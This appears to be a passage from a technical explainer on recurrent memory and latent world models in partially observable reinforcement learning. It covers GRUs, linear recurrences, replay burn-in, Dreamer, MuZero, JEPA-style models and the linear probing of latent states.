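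A memory can still be useful when the gradient is truncated. In *Remember Less, Adapt Longer*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that compresses its experience into a short summary every 32 steps. In their CountRecall task, the agent sees 104 cards one at a time and must say how many of a given category have appeared. It was right 98.9% of the time when the gradient passed through every summary, 91.4% when they cut the gradient at each summary, and 68.0% when they erased the summary every 32 steps. With the gradient cut, the parameters used only for writing the summary received no training, because a summary affects only later decisions, but the rest of the network still learned to use the summaries.

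Real-time recurrent learning updates the derivatives as the agent moves forward, so it doesn't need to go backward. The computation it requires rises with the fourth power of the number of units in a general network, so researchers use restricted networks. *Streaming Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability with Real-Time Recurrent Learning* (2026) reports two agents that learned this way without storing past episodes. Between them, they solved all five POPGym tasks in the study, though one agent failed on two.

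### Gates, linear recurrences and attention

The gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a common choice for the memory. At each step it computes a candidate state h̃ and mixes it with the old state:

hₜ = (1 − zₜ) hₜ₋₁ + zₜ h̃ₜ

Each coordinate of a GRU's state has its own gate z, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the new input and the old state. A gate near 0 preserves the coordinate, and a gate near 1 overwrites it. A GRU can therefore hold a count for a long time and clear it when a door opens. But it is slower to run, because the network has to compute each state before it can compute the next gate.

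A linear recurrence gives up this control:

hₜ = Λhₜ₋₁ + Boₜ

In the linear recurrent unit (LRU), Λ is a fixed list of complex numbers, one for each coordinate. Each number's magnitude sets how fast old inputs fade, and its angle sets how the coordinate rotates. Because hₜ is a weighted sum of past inputs, a computer can add the terms in pairs, then add those sums in pairs, and so on. With enough processors, a thousand steps take about ten rounds instead of a thousand. Many state-space models, a family of sequence models that includes the LRU, use this kind of update.

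A linear memory can stand in for the belief even though Bayes' rule is not linear. In the tiger problem, each sound raises or lowers the logarithm of the odds by 1.73, which a linear recurrence can do exactly. *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) proves that a linear memory can track the logarithm of the belief whenever the state changes deterministically and independently of the agent's actions. The inputs to that memory may still need nonlinear processing.

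Now suppose the tiger switches doors with probability 0.1 before each sound. However much evidence the agent had, its belief just before the next sound can't exceed 0.9, so the log odds can't exceed about 2.2. A linear update can't impose this ceiling, because it can only shrink the old value by a constant factor. Zhao and colleagues show that such shrinking is still good enough when random changes are rare. If the probability of a change is of order ε, the linear memory picks the wrong state at a rate of order ε log(1/ε), the same order as the best nonlinear method.

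The construction needs one coordinate for every state of the environment, which rules it out for Atari. If actions change the state, it also needs a different matrix for each action, but the LRU has only one. Some newer linear memories let the matrix depend on the input.

A transformer keeps a record of each step and, at every decision, takes a weighted average of the records, giving more weight to those more relevant to the current step. It can use a cue from 500 steps ago as directly as one from the last step, but its memory use grows with every step. In the comparison by Wang, Xue and colleagues, each record took 6 kilobytes, which adds up to about 5 gigabytes after a day at ten decisions per second. A sliding window limits memory use by deleting the oldest records, so it has the same weakness as frame stacking.

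Newer designs have not fully replaced the GRU. In *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2025), replacing it with a transformer or a state-space model reduced performance in every case. *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories* (2026) summarizes earlier work as showing that transformers remember well but fail to credit the right past actions for a reward.

### A comparison over longer runs

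Wang, Xue and colleagues compared several memories under the same training method. In their Key-to-Door task, an agent repeatedly searches a dark room for a hidden key and then a door, and should remember where both are. In MazeRunner, it has to reach three goals in order in a hidden maze and discover what its controls do. They trained each agent three times on 500-step tasks, then froze its parameters and tested it on 256 new tasks, including runs of 4,000 steps in the same room or maze.

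| Memory | Size after 4,000 steps | Doors in 500 steps | Doors, last 500 of 4,000 | Maze goals, last 500 of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 3.1 KB | 29.6 | 40.6 | 19.1 |
| Transformer, full history | 24.6 MB | 27.4 | 28.2 | 0.8 |
| Transformer, last 40 steps | 246 KB | 24.1 | 4.9 | 2.6 |
| Buffer of 32 steps plus summary | 250 KB | 29.1 | 46.0 | 26.6 |
| Same buffer, summary erased | 250 KB | 2.0 | 2.9 | 19.2 |

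On Key-to-Door at the trained length, the GRU matched the full-history transformer with about a thousandth of the storage. The transformer's records take up about 3 MB after 500 steps. The transformer was better at exact recall. On CountRecall questions about cards older than the buffer, it scored 99.8%, compared with 98.6% for the agent with the summary and 93.7% for the GRU.

The long runs are harder to interpret. They included sequence positions that neither transformer had been trained on, so the transformers' collapse doesn't show that attention works poorly as memory. The GRU scored no better in the maze than the agent with its summary erased, so the GRU's long-term memory may have contributed little there. The winning design is also the researchers' own, and they tested it with only three training runs.

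A variant of that design adds each new summary to the old one instead of replacing it. It performed about as well as the original at the trained length of 500 steps. By the end of the long maze runs, however, it reached 5.0 goals compared with the original's 26.6, and its summary vectors had grown to tens of times the size of the original's. This growth barely reduced the agent's reward within the first 500 steps, so training from reward did little to prevent it.

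### Stale states in the replay buffer

A segment from a replay buffer often starts in the middle of an episode, so the network needs a latent state to start from. The agent could save the state it had at the time, but training keeps changing the network, so the same state can come to mean something different. Suppose the tiger agent saved a latent state of 2 when its network stored the count, meaning that left was two sounds ahead. If the current network stores the logarithm of the odds, a 2 means that left is ahead by only slightly more than one sound.

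In *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues introduced R2D2, an agent for Atari games, and measured staleness by comparing the Q-values the network computed from a replayed state with those it computed from an accurate one. Starting from zeros caused larger errors than starting from the saved state, and the errors were worst early in the segment. To reduce them, the team used burn-in, which runs the current network over some earlier steps to refresh the latent state before training on the steps that follow. R2D2 quadrupled the previous best result on a set of 57 Atari games, though burn-in was only one part of the agent. *Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems* (2019) found no benefit from saved states over zeros when burn-in was used.

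Burn-in reduces the error in a starting state only as fast as the network forgets that state, so it helps least with the coordinates that retain information longest. *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?* (Wang, He and Jin, 2026) shows that, in the LRU, two different starting states followed by the same inputs converge at a rate set by the largest magnitude in Λ. After 40 steps of burn-in, a coordinate with magnitude 0.9 retains 1.5% of its initial error, one with magnitude 0.99 retains 67%, and a perfect counter retains all of it.

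Training a recurrent memory also takes a lot of computation. Clark, Evers and Hare (2025), in *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow*, calculate that R2D2's published settings, with 40 steps of burn-in and 80 of training, require 15,360 passes through the image-processing layers for every batch, a third of them for burn-in.

Current methods often recompute the latent state instead of saving it. Wang, Xue and colleagues replay each task from its first step under the current parameters, and Morad and colleagues do the same with whole episodes. Where that is impractical, *Approximate information state based convergence analysis of recurrent Q-learning* (2023) uses shorter training segments with a longer burn-in.

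Clark and colleagues process each image once with a fixed pretrained network and save the result. During training, only the recurrent layer has to run again over the last 160 steps, while a separate trainable network processes the current image. This takes 512 image passes per batch, but each batch updates 256 Q-values instead of 5,120, so the number of passes per value falls only from three to two. Even so, on five Atari games their agent scored 22.9% higher than one with an ordinary recurrent layer and took 84% less time. The ordinary agent had only 20 steps of context, because a longer context would have taken too long to train. When they saved image features from the changing network instead, performance fell only slightly, so somewhat outdated features seem tolerable.

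### What reward leaves open

If the recurrent network and its inputs never changed, saved states could not go stale. Wang, He and Jin gave GRUs and LRUs random parameters, froze them, and trained only the surrounding layers. These agents could recall information over hundreds of steps and did about as well as fully trained ones on most tasks, with modest losses on a few. An agent can therefore earn high reward on many tasks without training its memory's update rule, though earlier researchers had found that frozen networks failed at several counting tasks.

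Such a memory can even contain numbers that have nothing to do with the history. Wang, He and Jin construct a GRU with two coordinates. One is a fading average of past inputs, and the other follows

wₜ = ½wₜ₋₁ + ½ tanh(2wₜ₋₁)

which has no input at all. If w starts at 0 it stays at 0, and if it starts at about 0.96 it stays there. An output layer that ignores w works equally well in both cases. Someone who found the value 0.96 in the latent state could easily look for a meaning that isn't there.

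Reward also does not fully determine which histories share a latent state. The loss in Q-learning depends on h only through the Q-values. When two histories have the same value for every action, the network can give them the same latent state or different ones without changing the loss.

The choice can matter when the task changes. In the earlier game with two rooms, the green button was worth 0.9 in both, immediately in room A and through a later reward in room B. Suppose the later reward disappears and the red button now pays 0.5 in either room. If the rooms are equally common, an agent that can tell them apart can earn 0.7 on average by pressing green in A and red in B. An agent that merged them has to make the same choice in both, and earns at most 0.5 on average. Its output layer receives the same vector from both rooms, so retraining that layer alone can't raise that limit, and the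 encoder has to change. The example doesn't show how often trained networks merge histories in this way.

Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup (2026), in *Cohering Reinforcement Learning*, give a different argument against relying on reward alone. They argue that an agent without a full view of its environment has to construct a state, and that it can do so partly through its actions, as a person does by tidying a desk before working or writing an address in a notebook. These actions earn no immediate reward, and the usual learning rule, which assumes that the state is already complete, treats the missing information as noise. The agent may discover such habits by luck, but the rule gives it no reliable way to learn them. As practical support, they note that deep reinforcement learning systems routinely add training objectives meant to improve the latent state.

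They conclude that agents need a second principle, coherence, by which they mean a good fit between agent and environment rather than agreement among probabilities. They propose representing the environment's features and the agent's weights as complex numbers, and measuring coherence by how closely their angles match. If a feature and a weight both have length 1, their product adds 1 to the real part of the value when the angles agree and 0.5 when they differ by 60 degrees. The rest of the product is imaginary and represents the agent's unresolved confusion.

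The paper is conceptual, with no algorithm or experiment, and leaves the technical development to later work. Its argument also doesn't fully support its conclusion. If writing in a notebook leads to more reward later, then a policy that maximises reward will include it, and the difficulty is finding that policy. Harutyunyan and colleagues anticipate this reply and answer that an action can increase reward without reward being the principle that explains it. That answer concerns explanation and doesn't establish that training on reward must fail. Wang, Xue and colleagues' agent learned what to keep in its summary from reward alone, though on tasks where remembering led to more reward within 500 steps.

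## Training a latent state to predict

An agent that has not yet found the exit of a maze learns almost nothing from reward alone, but it receives a new observation at every step, and an encoder can learn by trying to predict that observation. This training usually produces latent dynamics as well as an encoder, so the agent has a latent world model in which it can try out actions before taking them. Designers disagree about whether the model should predict the observation itself, reward and value, or the next latent state, and the choice affects what the encoder can leave out.

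### Predicting observations

Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, introduced PlaNet, an agent that controls simulated robots from camera images. Its latent state is a pair (h, z), where h is the hidden state of a recurrent network and z is a vector drawn at random from a learned distribution. (In this model, z stands for the random part only.) At each time step, the model computes

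hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

prior: p(zₜ | hₜ)

posterior: q(zₜ | hₜ, oₜ)

The prior is the model's estimate of zₜ before it receives the new observation, and the posterior is its estimate afterwards. A decoder then predicts the image from hₜ and zₜ, and another network predicts the reward. Hafner and colleagues call this design a recurrent state-space model.

The latent state has a deterministic part and a random part because each makes up for a weakness in the other. Suppose a ball rolls behind a screen and may come out on either side. A purely deterministic model can make only one prediction, and training with squared error pushes that prediction toward a point between the two sides. With a random part, the ball can come out on the left in one rollout and on the right in the next. But a purely random latent state is a poor memory, because the model resamples every number at each step. The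 model could in principle learn to set some of the variances to zero, though Hafner and colleagues warn that training may not find this solution. In their experiments, planning worked well only with both parts.

The loss for one sequence is

Σₜ ( −ln p(oₜ | hₜ, zₜ) + KL[ q(zₜ | hₜ, oₜ) ‖ p(zₜ | hₜ) ] )

plus a term for the reward that has the same form as the first. PlaNet's decoder outputs the mean of a Gaussian with variance 1, so the first term is half the squared error over all pixels, plus a constant. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of ln(q/p) over values of z drawn from q. It is zero when the prior and posterior agree.

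If a light turns red or green with equal probability, the best prior before the observation gives each colour 0.5. If the posterior is then certain of red, the KL term is ln(1/0.5) ≈ 0.69 nats, or one bit. If the light stays red, the model can predict red at the next step, and the term drops to zero. The KL term therefore penalises the latent state only for recording what the model could not predict from the past.

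Together, the two terms give an upper bound on the negative log probability of all the observations, given the actions. That probability is the product of each observation's probability given everything before it. Lowering the bound therefore trains the model to predict the next observation from the history, so reconstruction trains the latent state to meet the strictest of the three requirements. The observation can influence the latent state only through the random draw of z. If it also had a direct path into h, the decoder could copy it from there and avoid the KL penalty.

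### How reconstruction can miss a small ball

A decoder would seem to protect everything visible, but the loss weights an object by its pixels and not by its importance. PlaNet's images have 64 × 64 pixels with three colour values each. Suppose a ball covers 2 × 2 pixels and differs from the background by 0.5 in every colour value. Leaving it out of the reconstruction adds

½ × 12 × 0.5² = 1.5

to the loss. If the ball is equally likely to be in any of 1,024 places and the past gives no clue, recording its position adds ln 1,024 ≈ 6.9 to the KL term. The loss is then lower if the encoder drops the ball.

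If the ball moves predictably, however, the 6.9 is added to the loss only once, while the reconstruction improves by 1.5 in every frame, so recording the ball lowers the total loss after five frames. A ball of 20 × 20 pixels would be worth recording from the first frame, since leaving it out adds 150 to the loss in each frame. A large flickering pattern on the wall would be worth recording for the same reason, whether or not it matters to the agent.

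Reward prediction gives the encoder another training signal to keep information about the ball, though possibly a weak one. PlaNet also models reward as a Gaussian with variance 1, so predicting 0 when the reward is 1 adds only 0.5 to the loss.

### Acting on imagined rollouts

PlaNet chooses actions by planning, without a policy network. At each step it samples many action sequences, rolls each one forward with the prior, and adds up the predicted rewards. It then samples new sequences around the best ones and repeats, a search called the cross-entropy method. After several rounds it takes the first action of the resulting plan, receives a new observation and plans again. The search doesn't need to generate images, because the model predicts rewards directly from the latent state. On average, PlaNet needed about 200 times less interaction with the environment than A3C, an agent without a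 world model, and performed better in the end.

Dreamer, PlaNet's successor, uses rollouts to train a policy, so it doesn't need to search when it acts. In *Dream to Control* (2019), each rollout starts from a latent state that the model inferred from stored experience. The policy chooses an action, the latent dynamics supply the next latent state, and the model predicts the reward. The first Dreamer passed gradients back through the latent dynamics to compute how a small change in an action would alter the predicted return.

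Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, describe the third version, DreamerV3. It rolls the model forward for 16 steps. Its discount factor is 0.997, so a reward 16 steps away still counts for 95% of its value, and most of the return may lie beyond the end of the rollout. A second network, the critic, estimates that remainder. Leaving aside the end of an episode, the training target at each step is

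Rₜ = rₜ + γ[ (1 − λ)vₜ₊₁ + λRₜ₊₁ ]

where v is the critic's estimate and λ sets how much weight goes to the rest of the rollout. With γ = 0.9, λ = 0.5, a reward of 1, a critic's estimate of 4 and a later target of 6, R is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. The critic learns to predict R. The policy learns to choose an action more often if R came out above the critic's estimate, and less often if it came out below. Unlike the first Dreamer, it does this without passing gradients through the latent dynamics.

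Using one set of training settings, DreamerV3 outperformed specialised methods across more than 150 tasks. Its designers report that it was also the first algorithm to collect diamonds in *Minecraft* without human data or a series of easier practice tasks.

### What goes wrong between the prior and the posterior

The KL term can fall in two ways. The prior can become a better forecast, or the encoder can put less information into the posterior. If the encoder ignored every observation, the prior could match the posterior perfectly, but the latent state would be useless. Reconstruction works against this form of collapse. DreamerV3 adds two safeguards, which appear in its loss:

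L = L_pred + max(1, KL[sg(q) ‖ p]) + 0.1 · max(1, KL[q ‖ sg(p)])

L_pred is the loss for predicting observations, rewards and whether the episode continues. The stop-gradient, sg, makes training treat whatever is inside its brackets as fixed, so the first KL term changes only the prior and the second changes the posterior. The second term has a tenth of the weight of the first, so most of the adjustment is to the prior. When the divergence is below 1 nat, the max operation switches off both KL terms and training minimizes only L_pred.

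This allowance also leaves some forecasting errors uncorrected. If the posterior is certain of one value of z, the KL terms stop contributing once the prior gives that value a probability of e⁻¹, or about 0.37. In a rollout, the model may then draw another value almost two times in three. The harm depends on whether the other values represent a minor difference, such as a slightly different shade of floor, or an important one, such as a ball on the wrong side of a wall.

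The model also learns to predict rewards from posterior latent states, which include information from the current observation, but in a rollout it must use prior latent states. If the prior produces a latent state in which the ball is partly on both sides of the wall, the reward predictor may never have been trained on anything like it. The policy, conversely, learns on prior latent states and then acts in the environment on posterior ones. Neither change would matter if the prior had the right distribution.

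Hafner and colleagues pointed out a related weakness in PlaNet's loss. The KL term compares the posterior only with a forecast made one step earlier, whereas planning depends on forecasts several steps ahead. The parameters that give a model of limited size its best one-step forecasts may not give its best longer forecasts, although a perfect one-step model would also be perfect over many steps. They therefore proposed latent overshooting, which uses the prior to forecast different numbers of steps ahead and compares each forecast with the posterior at that later step. It helped several of the models they tried, although the final PlaNet did well without it.

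### Predicting reward and value

MuZero has no decoder. Its encoder turns a window of recent observations into a latent state z⁰, and its latent dynamics then apply the actions from a recorded game to produce z¹, z² and so on. From these latent states the network predicts the reward for each action, the value, and a policy. Training adds up three errors over K steps:

Σₖ ( reward error + value error + policy error )

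The target for the reward is the reward the agent received. The target for the value is the final result in board games, and in Atari games it is the discounted sum of the next few rewards and a later value estimate. The target for the policy comes from a tree search, which explores possible action sequences inside the latent model. Actions the search tried more often get a higher target probability. The search usually finds better moves than the network proposes by itself, so the network improves by learning to match its results, and a better network also improves the search.

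This loss trains the latent state to predict value and reward. In Pong, the latent state has to keep the ball's position because it affects the value, even though the ball covers only a few pixels. The encoder can drop a large flickering background without raising the loss. But in the maze with no reward yet, it can also drop the agent's position.

MuZero's loss also allows one situation to have two different codes. The encoder might represent "one move from the exit" as (1, 0), while the latent dynamics produce (0, 1) for the same situation. If both vectors lead to the same predictions, the loss does not penalize the difference between them.

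During training, MuZero predicts from latent states that it has already rolled forward, as it does when planning. Dreamer's training is less like its planning in this respect, because its reward predictor learns from posterior latent states. MuZero's training and planning still differ, because the search tries actions that are not in the recorded game and may look more than K steps ahead.

TD-MPC2, which Hansen, Su and Wang introduced in 2024 for continuous control, adds a target for the next latent state. With e for the encoder and ẑ for the latent state rolled forward from an earlier observation, its loss has the form

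Σₖ wₖ ( ‖ẑₜ₊ₖ − sg(e(oₜ₊ₖ))‖² + reward error + value error )

where the weights w shrink for later steps and each of the three errors also has a weight of its own. The first error penalises the double coding that MuZero allows. TD-MPC2 plans by comparing short rollouts and adding an estimate of the value at the end of each.

The combination of reward and next latent state corresponds only approximately to an information state, because squared error matches the average next latent state and not its distribution. TD-MPC2 has no recurrent memory either, so it can't retain a cue that has disappeared from its input. *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (Bredis, Balagansky and colleagues, 2026) places MuZero and TD-MPC2 in one family because the task supplies the training signal in both. That signal is useful when rewards are frequent and only one task matters, but it carries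 little information about what a later task might need.

### Predicting the latent state without reward

A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, needs neither a decoder nor rewards. It encodes successive observations into vectors called embeddings and learns to predict the later embedding from the earlier one. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, trained such a model on recordings of images and actions. Its encoder turns each image into 192 numbers. A second network, the predictor, takes the last few embeddings and actions and predicts the next embedding. The prediction loss is

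L_pred = ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖²

By itself, this loss leads to collapse, and a calculation with a single number shows how training gets there.

Let each observation o have mean 0 and variance 1, and let the next one be 0.9o plus noise with variance 0.19. The encoder computes z = wo, and the predictor multiplies z by p to predict the next z. With the best predictor, p = 0.9, the remaining loss is 0.19w². No predictor can remove the noise, but training can lower the loss by shrinking w. At w = 1 the gradient is 0.38, so a step of size 0.1 reduces w to 0.962. Further steps shrink it toward zero, where the latent state contains no information.

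### Stop-gradients

One remedy is to put a stop-gradient on the target, so that training can change the prediction but not the embedding it has to match. In the example, the gradient for w becomes

2pw(p − 0.9)

which is zero when p = 0.9. The encoder then has no reason to shrink. If the predictor is still too weak, with p = 0.5 for example, w grows. If p is 1.2, w shrinks. A good predictor thus protects the encoder, but w = 0 still gives a loss of zero, so the stop-gradient changes the route that training takes without removing the bad solution.

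Guo, Avila Pires and colleagues (2020), in *Bootstrap Latent-Predictive Representations for Multitask Reinforcement Learning*, relied on this effect in a recurrent agent called PBL. One network predicts the embeddings of future observations from the latent state, and another predicts the latent state from the embedding of the current observation. Stop-gradients keep either loss from updating its target. They suggested that random starting parameters protect the agent because each network at first has to predict a random function of its target, which a constant output would do badly.

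To test whether PBL was collapsing, they added a second target that could not collapse, a fixed random function of each observation. The agent did no better with it, which fits their view that PBL was not collapsing. The experiment used only one benchmark, a set of 30 tasks in three-dimensional environments, so it doesn't prove that training avoids collapse elsewhere.

Many JEPA models combine the stop-gradient with a target encoder whose parameters slowly follow those of the main encoder, much like the target network in Q-learning. Maes and colleagues object that these methods do not, in general, minimise any well-defined loss, which makes it hard to say what a successful run has achieved.

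### Spreading the embeddings

LeWorldModel has no stop-gradient. It prevents collapse with a second term in the loss:

L = L_pred + 0.1 · SIGReg(Z)

SIGReg, from LeJEPA, measures how far the distribution of Z, a batch of embeddings, is from a standard Gaussian. In the one-number example, penalizing this distance would keep w near 1.

Comparing distributions in 192 dimensions is difficult, so SIGReg projects the embeddings onto 1,024 random directions and tests each set of projected values separately. If every projection of a distribution is a standard Gaussian, the whole distribution is one too. For projected values x₁, …, x_N, the test computes

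φ(t) = (1/N) Σₙ exp(itxₙ)

where i is the imaginary unit, and compares φ(t) with exp(−t²/2), its value for a standard Gaussian. It squares the size of the difference and adds up the result over a range of t. If the encoder maps every image to the zero vector, φ(t) is 1 for every t. At t = 2, the Gaussian value is 0.135, so the difference is 0.865 and the penalty is large.

PLDM, an earlier model of the same kind, uses separate loss terms to control variances, correlations and changes over time. Its loss has seven terms and six weights to tune, while LeWorldModel's has two terms and, in practice, one weight. On Push-T, in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into place, LeWorldModel's success rate was 18% higher than PLDM's. DINO-WM instead avoids collapse by freezing an encoder that other researchers trained on about 124 million images. The frozen encoder can't adapt to the task, and this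 one also produces far more numbers per image than LeWorldModel's. LeWorldModel planned up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM.

To act, LeWorldModel encodes an image of the goal, then uses PlaNet's search method to find actions whose predicted final embedding is closest to the goal's. On Push-T, each search compares 300 action sequences per round for up to 30 rounds. Each rollout has five steps of five actions, and the agent carries out all 25 actions before it looks again. During training, the predictor always receives embeddings of real images, but in a rollout it receives its own earlier predictions, so errors can build up. A JEPA without separate prior and posterior distributions can therefore have much the same mismatch between training and rollout as Dreamer.

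### What a spread-out embedding can omit

LeWorldModel is trained for transition consistency, with no condition on reward. SIGReg controls the distribution of the embeddings but not their content. Suppose one coordinate could record either the position of a small ball or the shade of the background, which differs between recordings but stays fixed within each. Either quantity can be scaled to look Gaussian. The shade is perfectly predictable and the ball's position probably isn't, so recording the shade gives the lower loss. Maes and colleagues observed something similar early in training, when images decoded from the embeddings mainly showed slowly changing features.

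The encoder also receives only one image at a time, so the embedding usually lacks velocity. The predictor can infer velocity by comparing successive embeddings (it receives three on Push-T), but this has the same limits as frame stacking.

The Gaussian target may cause problems in simple environments. In Two-Room, where a dot moves through a door between two rooms, LeWorldModel did worse than PLDM and DINO-WM. Maes and colleagues suggest that data with few independent variables cannot easily fill a Gaussian in 192 dimensions. But they also found that a probe could read the dot's position from LeWorldModel's embeddings as accurately as from PLDM's. They conclude that the embeddings probably didn't cause the poor result, and that the cause may be the latent dynamics or the planning. The experiments don't settle which explanation is right.

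### Dreamer without a decoder

Two models from 2026 keep Dreamer's recurrent state-space model and its imagined rollouts but replace the decoder with a prediction of embeddings. Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026), in *R2-Dreamer*, train a linear function of the latent state to match the embedding of the current image. They compute the correlation Cᵢⱼ, over a batch, between coordinate i of the linear function's output and coordinate j of the embedding. The loss is

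Σᵢ (1 − Cᵢᵢ)² + α Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cᵢⱼ²

This loss comes from an image-recognition method called Barlow Twins. It reaches zero only if matching coordinates are perfectly correlated and different coordinates are uncorrelated. With two coordinates, a constant output is uncorrelated with everything, so the loss is 2. If both coordinates contain the same information, all four correlations are 1 and the loss is 2α. A stop-gradient also blocks gradients through the target embedding, but the encoder still learns through the latent state.

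Morihira and colleagues tested whether their agent, R2-Dreamer, could detect small objects by shrinking the objects that mattered in five standard control tasks. In one task, where the agent has to swing a ball on a string into a cup, they reduced the ball to a twelfth of its usual size. R2-Dreamer did much better than DreamerV3 on these tasks, as one would expect if pixel error makes small objects easy to ignore. On 20 ordinary control tasks, it did about as well as DreamerV3, and it trained in 4.4 hours, compared with 7.0 for the researchers' own version of Dreamer.

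The new loss doesn't guarantee that the latent state represents the ball. The latent state has to match an embedding supplied by the encoder, so if the embedding leaves out the ball, the latent state can too without raising this part of the loss. The agent must also learn from the reward, which may have more influence once it no longer competes with errors over thousands of pixels. Morihira and colleagues did not test moving backgrounds, which would show more directly whether the agent learns to ignore irrelevant detail.

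Another common remedy for collapse, shifting training images at random and requiring similar outputs for the shifted copies, can hurt performance. DreamerPro, an earlier agent without a decoder, depends on these shifts. When Morihira and colleagues removed them, its performance fell close to that of a Dreamer with no image-related loss. But when they added shifts to R2-Dreamer, it did significantly worse on the tasks with tiny objects, perhaps because moving an image by a few pixels can obscure the exact position of something only a few pixels wide.

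Bredis and colleagues argue that in a partially observable problem, the latent state must help predict what comes next as well as match the current embedding. Their agent, NE-Dreamer, uses the same type of loss but predicts the embedding of the next image. It makes this prediction with a transformer, from the latent states and actions so far. On four memory and navigation tasks, NE-Dreamer did much better than DreamerV3 and R2-Dreamer with networks of the same size. Changing the target back to the current embedding eliminated nearly all of the gain, and removing the transformer also greatly reduced performance.

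That second finding is harder to interpret because the transformer can look up earlier latent states, so the latest one need not contain everything required for the prediction. The policy, however, receives only the latest one. The good scores suggest that useful information reaches the policy, but the loss does not require this.

Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, compared DreamerV3, R2-Dreamer and NE-Dreamer in agents that first explored without task rewards, guided by measures such as novelty or prediction error. They then trained policies for specific tasks inside the resulting models. DreamerV3 generally did best, both in robot control from joint readings and in Craftax, a game of gathering and crafting. Among the exceptions, R2-Dreamer did well when a simulated walker using joint readings had to transfer from standing to walking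 and running. Keller and colleagues caution that the three models also differ in their prediction networks and loss weights, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reconstruction.

One plausible reason for the different ranking is that task reward did not shape the latent state during exploration. A decoder retains many visible details before anyone knows which ones a task will need. R2-Dreamer and NE-Dreamer were trained with task rewards in their designers' own tests, so dropping detail was less risky.

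### Inputs, targets and guarantees

The last column of the table shows what would hold if training reached the best possible loss on unlimited data. None of the models is guaranteed to reach that loss in an actual training run, or to learn a latent state whose coordinates match physical quantities.

| Model | Input to the encoder | Training targets | Guarantee at the best possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
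| PlaNet | Previous latent state, last action, new image | Current image and reward; agreement of prior and posterior | Correct probabilities for future images and rewards, if the model is flexible enough |
| DreamerV3 | Same as PlaNet | Same, plus whether the episode continues | Weaker than PlaNet's, because the prior may differ from the posterior by 1 nat at no cost |
| MuZero | Window of recent observations | Reward, value and search policy over K steps | Correct predictions of these targets along recorded action sequences; none for observations or the next latent state |
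| TD-MPC2 | Current observation, or a short stack of images | Reward, value and next latent state | Correct average reward, value and next latent state; collapse remains possible where rewards do not vary |
| LeWorldModel | One image | Next embedding; Gaussian spread of embeddings | No collapse, and a correct average forecast from the last few embeddings; none for reward |
| R2-Dreamer | Same as PlaNet | Current embedding, reward and continuation; agreement of prior and posterior | A linear formula recovers the image embedding from the latent state, but the embedding may omit objects |
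| NE-Dreamer | Same as PlaNet | Next embedding, reward and continuation; agreement of prior and posterior | The best available match to the next embedding from all latent states so far, not from the latest one alone |

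## Finding out what the latent state contains

Training on reward or prediction does not make the coordinates of a latent state correspond to physical quantities, so researchers have to measure what an agent has stored. They usually use a probe, a small model trained afterwards to predict a known quantity from the frozen latent state.

### Fitting and checking a probe

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a recurrent agent that steers a cart from camera images keeps track of the cart's velocity. The auditor freezes the agent's parameters and runs many episodes in a simulator, recording the latent state h and the true velocity v at every step. A linear probe then predicts

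v̂ = w · h + c

with the weights w and constant c that give the smallest squared error. Ridge regression, a common variant, also penalises large weights, which helps when h has many coordinates.

The auditor tests the probe on episodes that played no part in the fit. Holding out single steps would be too easy, because neighbouring steps of an episode are nearly identical. The usual score is

R² = 1 − Σ(v − v̂)² / Σ(v − v̄)²

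where v̄ is the average velocity in the test data. Perfect predictions score 1, guessing the average every time scores 0, and anything worse than that scores below 0.

The auditor should compare the probe's score with three baselines. The first is the score after refitting the probe with each episode's velocities replaced by those of a different episode. This score should be about zero. If it isn't, the test data may have leaked into the fit, or all episodes may share a trend that the probe has picked up. The second is the score of the same probe fitted to the current image alone, which shows how much the agent's memory adds. For example, the cart's position is visible in every image, so a high score for position is not evidence of memory. The third is the score of a probe on the same network with random parameters, which shows how much training adds.

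The auditor should also estimate how much information about velocity the recorded observations and actions contain, by training a separate network to predict velocity directly from them. If that network scores 0.30, a probe that scores 0.25 on the latent state recovers nearly all the information that the network does. If the network scores 0.99, a probe score of 0.25 means that most of the available information is either missing from the latent state or hard for the probe to extract.

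Even then, the probe may be detecting some other quantity that happens to predict the target. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*. They gave six language models, networks trained to predict text, long strings of letters generated by hidden Markov models. They probed the networks' activations, the numbers computed in their internal layers, for the belief over the hidden states. Probes on the best layers scored between 0.83 and 0.99, while probes for shuffled or random beliefs scored close to zero.

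But a language model has to compute the probabilities of the next letter anyway, and these are a linear function of the belief. Balcells and colleagues therefore measured how well the next-letter probabilities alone predict the belief. In one of their four families of hidden Markov models, these probabilities predict it perfectly, so a linear probe cannot show whether the language model represents the belief or only the probabilities. In two families the activations predicted the belief better than the next-letter probabilities did, and in the last the result varied. Remembering recent letters was also enough to predict much of the belief. When the researchers fed in letters that were independent of earlier ones, probes could still recover much of the belief computed from the last few letters.

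### What linear and nonlinear probes can establish

One of the encoders in the earlier cart example stored the position x and the quantity w = v + x², where v is the velocity. Suppose x and v are independent standard Gaussian variables. The best linear prediction of v is a third of w plus a constant, with an R² of only 0.33. A probe that can square x recovers v exactly. The scores differ because of the probes, since both use the same latent state, which contains all the information about velocity.

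A high score from a linear probe means that the next layer of a network could easily use the quantity, since most layers begin with a linear map. The information may still be present if the score is low.

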